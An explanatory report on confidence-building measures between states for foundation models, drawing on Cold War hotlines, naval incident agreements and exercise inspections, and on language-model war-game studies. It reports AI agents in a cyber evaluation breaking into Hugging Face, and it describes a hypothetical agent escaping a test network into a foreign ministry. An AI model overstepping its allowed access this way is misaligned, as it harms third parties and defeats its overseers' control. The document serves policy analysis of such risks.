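# Confidence-building measures for foundation models

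## What are confidence-building measures, and why were they proposed for foundation models?

Confidence-building measures are steps that rival states take to make their actions and intentions clearer to one another, to avoid a war that neither wants. Examples include a direct line between two capitals, advance notice of large troop exercises, and invitations for the other side's officers to observe them. Most of these measures are voluntary, and none of them removes weapons. The term entered diplomacy at the Helsinki conference on European security in 1975, though the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on their hotline in 1963. In 2023, participants in a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California proposed a set of such measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products like OpenAI's ChatGPT. In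 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### What counts as a confidence-building measure

The United Nations' disarmament office defines confidence-building measures by their purposes: to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, lower military tension and build trust between countries. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adopts this definition, which is broad enough to cover much ordinary diplomacy. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre are more concrete in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They use four categories from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road"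 for military operations, and limiting military readiness and operations.

Confidence-building measures are related to arms control but differ from it. States that sign an arms control agreement promise not to research, build, field or use some weapon, while those that adopt a confidence-building measure keep the weapon and give up some secrecy. Desjardins's heading about limits blurs this distinction a little. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, a later UNIDIR report by Puscas, gives the example of the Vienna Document of 1999, in which European states restricted how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops they would hold within three years. The restriction applied to exercises, not to the size of their armies.

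Confidence-building measures also differ from domestic regulation. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) explain that regulation governs dealings between companies and consumers, while confidence-building measures make relations between states more predictable. The same tool can serve both purposes. A label on AI-generated video protects viewers at home, and it becomes a confidence-building measure when a foreign ministry relies on it to decide whether a president really gave the speech in a clip.

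Because the measures are voluntary, they have predictable weaknesses. Puscas's framing paper lists selective implementation, deception, and governments that change course when their domestic politics change. The measures also don't address the causes of a conflict. But a voluntary practice can become an expectation. According to Puscas's later report, specialists at a UNIDIR workshop observed that states faced stern political reactions when they abruptly dropped a long-standing measure.

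### Why rivals misjudge each other

Why would two governments that both want peace need any of this? They could just tell each other so.

Part of the problem, as Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes its neighbour less safe. Where defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones, the neighbour cannot tell which it is facing. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why talking does not resolve this uncertainty. A government has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and it has reasons to misstate both. It may exaggerate them to win better terms, or understate them to preserve surprise. Its rival knows this and discounts what it hears.

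A message that costs nothing to send, and that a liar would send just as readily, is cheap talk. A costly signal is one that a hostile sender would find hard or expensive to imitate. The difference is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the probability, in one government's eyes, that its rival is peaceful, and suppose that a peaceful rival always sends the signal while a hostile one sends it with probability q. After seeing the signal, the government should put the probability that the rival is peaceful at

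p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Say that p is 0.5. Both kinds of rival will announce that they have no plans to attack, so q is 1 and the announcement leaves the probability at 0.5. An invitation to observe an exercise is different. A state that means to turn the exercise into an invasion would be inviting witnesses to its own surprise, and might risk it one time in five. With q at 0.2, the probability rises to about 0.83. (The figures are only for illustration; nobody can measure q.)

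Even a statement that can't be verified can be believed when neither side gains by lying. Two captains on a collision course both want to avoid a crash, so each can believe the other about which way he will turn. In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre base their whole case for confidence-building measures on shared interests of this kind. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that war might come, but both wanted any war to start by decision rather than by accident. A measure can be credible either because the parties want the same thing or because it burdens a state that cheats more than an honest one. A proposal for AI that meets neither condition will probably not reassure anybody. Horowitz and Scharre similarly argue that a government's published principles for the ethical use of military AI are unconvincing if its conduct contradicts them, and that its public promises to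 test AI weapons properly are more credible if it also spends heavily on testing.

### From military AI to foundation models

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that these Cold War arrangements could be one model for managing the risks of AI competition between armed forces. In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre developed the suggestion into a list of possible measures. They worried, for example, that if an uncrewed vehicle fired on another country's troops in a contested area, that country could not tell whether the attack was a signal from political leaders or something no human had intended. Their list includes markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, areas that autonomous systems stay out of, and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents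 at sea. They presented these as ideas for study and did not advocate any particular one.

Confidence-building measures appealed partly because a ban on military AI looked so hard to achieve. AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concedes that a ban on every military application is probably infeasible. The vocabulary also spread. CGTN (2022), the Chinese state broadcaster, quoted Horowitz and Scharre's definition of the measures in a piece that also discussed China's own position paper on military AI. Puscas's framing paper drew heavily on the same American authors and kept their focus on armed forces. It also took from Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney the idea that states can add small measures over time, provided that the early ones build trust.

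All of this concerned systems that armed forces buy and deploy. A foundation model is trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. An AI agent is a foundation model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps with little supervision of each one. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable foundation models. Most frontier developers are private companies, which has large consequences for measures that were designed for states.

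Foundation models fit the older proposals badly. The UN talks on conventional weapons deal with things that the parties have identified as weapons, and a language model is not obviously one, though it can still influence a conflict. Shoker and colleagues add that a foundation model's capabilities are not obvious when training ends, and that new ones often come to light only through later testing. In Fearon's argument, governments know their own strength, but a government with a new foundation model may be unable to describe the model accurately even if it wants to.

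Shoker and colleagues therefore prefer measures that are informal and quick to change. Such measures can start small and need fewer parties than a treaty does, and states that would not stake their credibility on a treaty may join. Shoker and colleagues also count it as an advantage that states can easily discard the measures. This helps while the technology is changing fast, but it is less of an advantage for a government wondering whether its rival will still honour the arrangement in a crisis.

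### The 2023 workshop

The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The proceedings have 23 named authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), the University of California and several research centres. Shoker and colleagues note that other participants chose to stay anonymous. No named author listed an affiliation with a government or a Chinese institution. That is a real limitation for a list of steps that adversaries are supposed to take together, and the list is therefore not evidence of what Beijing would accept.

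The paper lists seven measures and sorts them into four categories adapted from a UN repository of military measures. It acknowledges that the categories overlap.

| Category | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | Crisis hotlines | To ask who or what caused an event, and to make red lines clear |
| Communication and coordination | Incident sharing | To pool reports of failures and near misses |
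| Transparency | Model, transparency and system cards | To publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results |
| Transparency | Content provenance and watermarks | To show where a text, image or recording came from |
| Observation and verification | None on the list | |
| Cooperation and integration | Collaborative red teaming | To probe a model together for dangerous capabilities |
| Cooperation and integration | Table-top exercises | To rehearse a crisis around a table |
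| Cooperation and integration | Dataset and evaluation sharing | To give developers common material for safety training and tests |

The empty row matters because the list contains many ways to tell a rival something but few ways for the rival to check it. Shoker and colleagues discuss verification, citing chemical weapons inspections and the observation flights of the Open Skies Treaty, but software is harder to verify because it spreads easily and evades monitoring. Hardware controls are easier to enforce, though Shoker and colleagues expect them to be insufficient against misuse. They also note that adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate their models' capabilities in system cards, which is the problem Fearon described. They propose backing the cards with joint testing.

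States dislike showing rivals what they have. In response, the workshop proceedings argue that performance and safety are separate lines of research. For example, a model's ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give the details of bomb-building is a safety mitigation. Rivals could therefore work together on safety while keeping their performance research private. Companies already publish safety tools, including tests for models and methods for tracing content.

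This seems right for some of the list and doubtful for the rest. A watermarking standard doesn't teach anyone to build a stronger model. But testing a model for dangerous knowledge reveals what it knows, and the same authors describe red teaming of foundation models as often a search for capabilities. Dataset sharing raises a similar problem. The proposed datasets would teach models to refuse dangerous requests, including requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and US arms-export rules restrict some of the relevant information. Many developers avoid the problem by testing only with information that the rules don't cover, which presumably leaves out some of the most dangerous material.

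The paper excludes cyber risks because, according to a footnote, existing work on the law of cyber operations, NATO's statements on cyber war and the UN's norms for state behaviour meant that the topic deserved its own forum. This was defensible in 2023. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report had already described cyberspace as poorly suited to confidence-building, since the United States, China and Russia had no clearly shared interests there.

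This now looks like a serious limitation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, as the AI evaluation organisation METR described in a report that August. Employees of both companies helped write the 2023 proceedings. If the target had been a foreign ministry, its government could easily have mistaken the intrusion for a state attack. A hotline or an incident report could still help in such a case, but the proceedings do not examine how.

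### The view from the United Nations

Interest in the measures grew after the workshop. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, a Lawfare article reported that experts in industry, universities and government apparently agreed that confidence-building measures were an important step. By then, UNIDIR had published *AI and International Security*, a survey of the risks, and widened its project beyond military uses.

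In May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored ten suggested measures from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and expected impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy was the most acceptable, at 3.7, and scored 3.3 for impact. Agreements about particular high-risk applications, which could include promises not to use AI in certain settings, scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. A new UN expert group on the subject scored lowest on both, at 2.5 and 2.7.

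States probably have some preference for measures that commit them to less, but the gaps between scores are a few tenths of a point, and regular talks between armed forces scored well on both counts (3.4 and 3.5). Puscas's later report treats the figures as illustrative of the states that took part.

UNIDIR's list differs a lot from the workshop's. It has no crisis hotline, system cards or watermarks. Most of its items are government actions, such as legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, military dialogues and stronger controls against proliferation. It also includes measures of restraint, a category in the UN repository that the workshop dropped. The delegates also pressed for training and expertise for states that do not develop AI, a topic that gets little attention in the 2023 proceedings.

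The sharpest disagreement is about how many parties the measures should involve. Shoker and colleagues see it as an advantage that confidence-building measures can involve few parties. Several delegates at UNIDIR's meeting feared that small groups would settle on local standards that would be "impossible" to broaden later, and that malicious actors could move to countries without constraints. Others there pointed out that bilateral and regional measures had made real progress in other fields.

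Who is right depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, a gap in one country's safeguards puts every country at risk, and the delegates have a strong case. If the worry is that two nuclear powers will misread each other, those two can do a great deal without waiting for the rest. The incident channel of September 2026, for example, has only two parties. Waiting could also mean a long delay, because global talks on the governance of military AI are deadlocked, according to Romansky (2025) in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*.

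## What did the Cold War measures achieve, and under what conditions?

The evidence that the Cold War measures helped is uneven. It is strongest for the 1972 naval agreement on incidents at sea, which gets far less public attention than the hotline.

### The direct line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and both governments afterwards wanted a faster channel. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* of June 1963 set up a direct link and required each government to keep it working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link carried printed text by teletype rather than voice. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. According to *Hotline*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans wanted to reserve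 the link for crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step".

The hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Until then, the two sides had used it only for New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a website about an attack on an American ship that week. The message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records, and Lyndon Johnson's reply reached Moscow an hour later. The Americans were not quite ready, because their terminal was in the Pentagon, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have it extended to the White House.

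Three days later, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, a US Navy ship gathering intelligence off the Egyptian coast. The Navy sent aircraft to the scene, and Soviet commanders could have taken them for the start of an American intervention. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack and the aircraft. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, considered this a very successful use of the line because it prevented a danger of war through misunderstanding, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* in the State Department's records. This is the clearest case of the hotline working as intended, although Thompson took part in the exchange himself and nobody can say how Moscow would have reacted without the message.

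On 10 June, Kosygin used the hotline to send a threat. Documents in *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that his message left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. Washington time and reached Johnson by 9:05. It warned that the Soviet Union might take whatever steps were necessary, "including military". According to a *Memorandum for the Record* of the White House meeting, Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military". One official left to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. The hotline let Johnson's advisers read the threat accurately, but it did not make either side less willing to threaten.

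The next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, provides weaker evidence of the hotline's value. On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the line to protest against Israeli violations of a ceasefire, according to the National Security Archive. His letter arrived at 12:36 p.m., and Richard Nixon answered at 1:10, saying he understood that the Egyptians were to blame. A much graver message arrived at 10 p.m. the next day. In it, Brezhnev proposed joint action to enforce the ceasefire and suggested that Moscow might otherwise act alone. The surviving copy is in the papers of Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and is not marked as a hotline message. It probably came through the embassy, as did the reply that Dobrynin passed to Kissinger on 25 October.

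Kissinger and other officials, meeting while Nixon was indisposed, responded by raising the US nuclear alert to Defcon 3, a heightened state of readiness. Accounts differ on why. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) points to intelligence about a Soviet ship believed to be carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, attributes the Soviet side of the episode to "bad crisis management" rather than a plan to subvert American influence. Either way, the two governments came close to a confrontation even though a working hotline was available. Leaders can use a hotline to explain their actions, but they have to choose to do so, and the other side has to believe them.

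The American and Soviet governments thought the hotline between them was worth keeping, and they modernised it under agreements in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The 1984 agreement added facsimile machines, which could send maps and charts.

### Rules for two navies

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making repeated close passes of an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. Warships from the two navies had been bumping each other and staging mock attacks for years. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement, and they kept those sessions away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

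The agreement regulates conduct but does not limit the size of either fleet. Ships must not point weapons at the other side's vessels in simulated attacks, shine searchlights at their bridges, or hinder carriers launching aircraft. Ships on surveillance duty must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each side generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to FAS's summary of the terms. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

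The two navies also adopted a common set of signals, listed in the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders. "UY3" followed by a number means that a gunnery exercise is about to begin and gives the direction of the hazard. "ZL3" means that the ship has received a signal but did not understand it, which gives a confused captain an alternative to guessing.

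After an incident, the two navies communicate through naval attachés at their embassies. The U.S. Navy tells its officers that these exchanges are not diplomatic protests. A commander reports the incident at once and follows up within 15 working days with a chronology, a chart of the ships' movements and, ideally, video. Delegations from both navies then review the cases at an annual meeting. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

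Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that after the US-Soviet agreement, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, though he takes the figure from another author and does not say how the incidents were counted. He also notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war without a serious incident, despite the tension between their governments.

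Incidents had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, before there was any agreement, and rose again in 1970, according to the National Defense University's *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, which attributes the dip partly to American complaints. A comparison that starts from a bad year will therefore overstate the agreement's effect. The historian David Winkler, who wrote the standard account, finds a dramatic fall in both the number and the severity of incidents. But McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, objects that he uses almost no Russian sources. It is unclear whether Soviet officers agreed about who was usually at fault.

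The agreement also covers only the high seas. It had no rule for what happened in 1988, when Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The annual review was still useful. At that summer's meeting, a Soviet admiral called such passages needlessly provocative, and the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. By McKinney's account, it did so the following year, in an implicit bargain in which Moscow acknowledged the right of passage.

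### Exercises, observers and inspections

An army preparing to invade looks a lot like an army on exercise. Warsaw Pact forces exercised in and around Czechoslovakia in the months before they invaded it in August 1968. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce large exercises in advance. They tightened the rules in the Stockholm Document of 1986 and again in the Vienna Document of 1990 and its later versions.

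| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, as revised in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | As in 1986, plus visits to check annual data on forces |

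States could easily follow the Helsinki rules only in part. The Solidarity crisis in Poland was the kind of situation the states had written the rules for, but when the Soviet Union announced a vast exercise called Zapad-81 in September 1981, it left out the number of troops, and the United States accused it of breaking its commitment.

The inspections agreed at Stockholm were a much bigger step. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Moscow had refused for decades to allow such inspections on its territory. Because foreign officers could now check announcements of exercises, a state that made a false one risked being caught.

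It is harder to show that the regime prevented any conflict. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was already seeking better relations with the West, and the Soviet Union withdrew its forces from Eastern Europe within a few years. The inspections probably helped Western governments believe him, but the inspections were hardly tested between governments close to war.

The regime later failed that test. The Vienna Document exempts exercises that come without warning to the troops, and Russia used this exemption heavily to hold large "snap" exercises. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the level that requires observers, and several Western governments thought the real number was far higher. Under another provision, a state can ask a neighbour to explain unusual military activity and should get an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine asked Russia in April 2021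 and again in February 2022, before Russia invaded on the 24th, but did not get the explanation it sought.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed states to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It broke down in the same period. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia left in December 2021.

The Vienna Document still had some use in 2022. If peaceful governments nearly always answer questions about their troops, a refusal to answer is a warning, which other governments could consider alongside their satellite images. But better notification would not have stopped the war, because Russia started it deliberately.

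### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The September 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers set up a deliberately routine channel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Senators John Warner and Sam Nunn championed the idea. Warner had earlier signed the naval agreement as navy secretary. The United States put its center in the State Department, the Soviet Union put its own in the defence ministry, and both opened in 1988. Staff at each end are on duty around the clock and exchange messages in standard formats, while leaders still have the hotline for crises.

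In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before test-firing a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead should land. A radar operator who sees a missile rise can then compare it with the notice. Arms control treaties added many more notifications. Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 by early 2023. In 2013, they also set up a channel between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for reporting cyber incidents.

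The best evidence that these launch notifications were useful is that both governments kept sending them, although no historian can point to a war that one prevented. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it said that it would continue to announce missile launches. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), written after the last limits on American and Russian nuclear forces had lapsed, concludes that modest and clearly defined launch agreements between two parties have been durable and successful.

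A notice helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket off Norway, and Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

### Do such measures cause peace, or follow it?

Sceptics argue that the measures deserve little credit because relations improved first. Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the hostility that makes an arms control agreement desirable also makes it unobtainable, so rivals agree when they no longer need to. The dates fit this argument quite well. The naval agreement came with the détente of the early 1970s, while the inspections and the risk reduction centers came with Gorbachev. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, observes that many arms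 controllers regard 1988 to 1998 as a golden era. Relations were also at their warmest in those years. When relations soured, the Vienna Document and Open Skies failed. Marie-France Desjardins, whose categories Horowitz and Scharre borrowed, warned of "the risks of overselling the process" in the subtitle of her 1996 study of confidence-building measures.

One reply to the sceptics comes from the Canadian scholar James Macintosh, who argued in *Confidence Building in the Arms Control Process* (1996) that officials who work out such measures together can come to see the other side differently, provided that both sides are already dissatisfied with the existing relationship. This is plausible but hard to test, since the condition concedes part of the sceptics' argument.

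The naval agreement is a better answer because it outlasted the détente that produced it. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly violated the agreement around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. American admirals considered postponing the annual review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon lawyer, objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim a breach and demand renegotiation. The Americans went to Moscow in May. They declined the lavish social programme outside the capital, and their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. By Winkler's account, the meetings of 1981 to 1983 were cordial, although these were some of the worst years of the Cold War.

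The National Defense University's study gives three reasons why both sides agreed: fear that an incident would escalate, the growing similarity of their surveillance operations, and détente. Fear was probably the most important, according to the study, though the evidence does not allow a precise weighting. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that his admirals worried about inexperienced young captains far from home, a concern that rivals can have without liking each other.

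The sceptics seem right that better relations make agreements easier to reach, and that no agreement of this kind ended the rivalry. But Gray's paradox is too strong for the naval case, where the agreement was useful because the hostility continued. The evidence is fairly good that it made collisions rarer and easier to settle, which is the standard it should be judged by. It did not end them, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* counts more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the United States and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The American and Russian navies have sometimes gone several years without meeting, but according to the U.S. Navy they were still holding reviews in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea.

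### Conditions for success

The record suggests five conditions that a proposal for AI would need to meet to resemble the measures that worked, though four cases are too few to establish any of them firmly.

1. Each side can observe the thing in question. Ships, tank columns and missile launches are hard to hide. Submerged submarines are not, and the naval agreement covers submarines only on the surface. UN experts on outer space later proposed asking, for every measure, who will carry it out and who will be able to confirm that they did, as Puscas reports.
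2. The governments command the forces involved. A Soviet admiral who promised to end a practice could order his captains to end it. Pedrozo opposed a copy of the agreement with China partly because law-enforcement vessels, fishing trawlers and cargo ships did most of the harassing there, and a deal between navies would not bind them.
3. There are few parties. Eleven other NATO members wanted similar protection at sea, and each signed its own agreement with Moscow, as the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* shows. The Vienna Document is a partial exception, since dozens of states operated it for decades. But any of them can block a change, and they have agreed on no major revision since 2011.
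4. The parties agree on what counts as an event. A threshold of 13,000 troops is clear, though it also tells a state how many to declare if it wants to avoid observers. The naval agreement shows that some vagueness is tolerable. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances and the Americans refused. Moss, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, argues that fixed distances might now help, because a captain has to guess when a low, fast pass by a Russian jet has become a hostile act.
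5. The parties use the measure routinely. The navies met every year and the risk reduction centers exchange messages in ordinary times, so the people involved know the procedure before a crisis. The hotline had carried little more than greetings before 1967, and its terminal was in the wrong building.

Even all five would not be enough if one side wanted the risk. The National Defense University's study argues that China harassed American surveillance ships to make their missions more dangerous and so persuade the United States to stop them. Appeals to the safety of sailors had little effect. One Chinese officer told his American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but cared more about national security.

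## How could a foundation model lead states into a conflict neither intended?

Shoker and colleagues describe three ways a foundation model could start a conflict that neither side wants: a system can malfunction, people can misuse a system that works, or uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave can stop a state from signalling clearly to its rival. The case for confidence-building measures in AI depends on these risks, but they acknowledged in 2023 that the risks from foundation models were mostly unconfirmed, and they argued from older technologies instead.

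The evidence is still thin. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, in November 2026 that there were still few concrete scenarios for how an AI error might trigger or prolong a war. Four possible scenarios are that an AI agent breaks into a foreign network and the victim blames a government; that officers act on a model's bad advice; that a government believes fabricated content in a crisis; and that a state misjudges its rival's AI and acts because it thinks it will soon be too late.

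### An agent's intrusion looks like a state attack

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find security flaws in a practice network. The agent escapes that network and breaks into a computer at another country's foreign ministry, because data stored there would help it finish the task. The ministry's security staff trace the intrusion to servers in a rival country. They can't easily tell whether a spy, a criminal or stray software was responsible, since all three would use much the same techniques. When their government demands an explanation, the rival government may know nothing about the company's test, and it would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty. If the two countries are already in a crisis, the victim may treat the intrusion as the start of an attack and retaliate.

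OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, but it is conjecture that a similar intrusion could lead states into conflict. States spy on one another's networks constantly and rarely respond with force, so an intrusion at a ministry would probably lead only to a protest. The danger is greater if an agent strays into a network that handles missile warning or military communications, because the victim may fear that it is about to lose the ability to respond to an attack.

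### Officers trust a model's advice too much

An officer in a crisis may have thousands of intercepts and images to go through in an hour, so he asks a model to summarise them and suggest options. Shoker and colleagues warn that such summaries can introduce errors into intelligence data, and that plausible falsehoods are hard to spot in a hurry. If a summary includes a false report that enemy missiles are moving, the officer's commander may disperse his own forces, and the other side will see the dispersal without knowing that an error prompted it.

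A foundation model could lead a state into an unintended conflict even if its government has pledged to keep humans in control of military decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who carry out a model's advice with little thought have effectively left the model in charge. Time pressure makes this more likely. Tong Zhao, a Princeton scholar quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time.

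Shoker and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the most sophisticated air defence system of its day. In the workshop's account, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew stuck to that first reading even after the system had corrected itself. The commander of the USS Sides, another American ship nearby, had worked out that the plane was civilian, but he did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis was more reliable than his own judgment.

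The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put much more weight on the crew's errors. Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one of them had associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Fogarty concluded that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The investigation's main finding rests on the ship's recorded data, although the Navy had an obvious interest in defending an expensive system. The investigation also recommended that Aegis display altitude more clearly.

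The crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data in favour of what they feared, so their error is a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. The commander of the Sides did make that mistake. A language model could make both errors worse. The crew could have checked the altitude on a screen, whereas an officer reading a fluent summary may have no correct figure in front of him. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the shootdown, but it called the act deliberate, which is the kind of misreading that confidence-building measures are meant to prevent.

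### War games with language models

Researchers have mostly studied how models would behave in a crisis by having them play war games. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model govern eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training; Anthropic's Claude 2; and Meta's Llama 2. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points. The researchers scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

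All five models escalated early, even when the game began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the course of a game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training in about 7%. Starting the game with a cyberattack by one nation on another did not consistently raise escalation scores. This is mildly reassuring about stray intrusions, but the experiment did not test what happens when the victim blames the wrong nation.

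Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a two-move wargame of a crisis between the United States and China with national security experts (107 in the published version, 214 in another) and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's choices, which makes it harder to infer a model's "real" preferences from a game.

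Models are sometimes more cautious than human players. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game from December 2023 in which human staff played China against two separate American teams, one of people and one run by AI. The AI team was more cautious. According to the institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024), China invaded Taiwan on the last turn against the AI team but backed down against the humans. This was only one game, but it suggests that an adviser's caution doesn't guarantee safety.

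Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found far more nuclear use with newer models. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players declared an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no player chose any of the eight options that conceded something. When a player took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

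The rules explain part of this. The side that escalated more on a given turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that escalates under such rules may simply be playing to win. Twelve of the games also had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully isolate the effect of the deadline.

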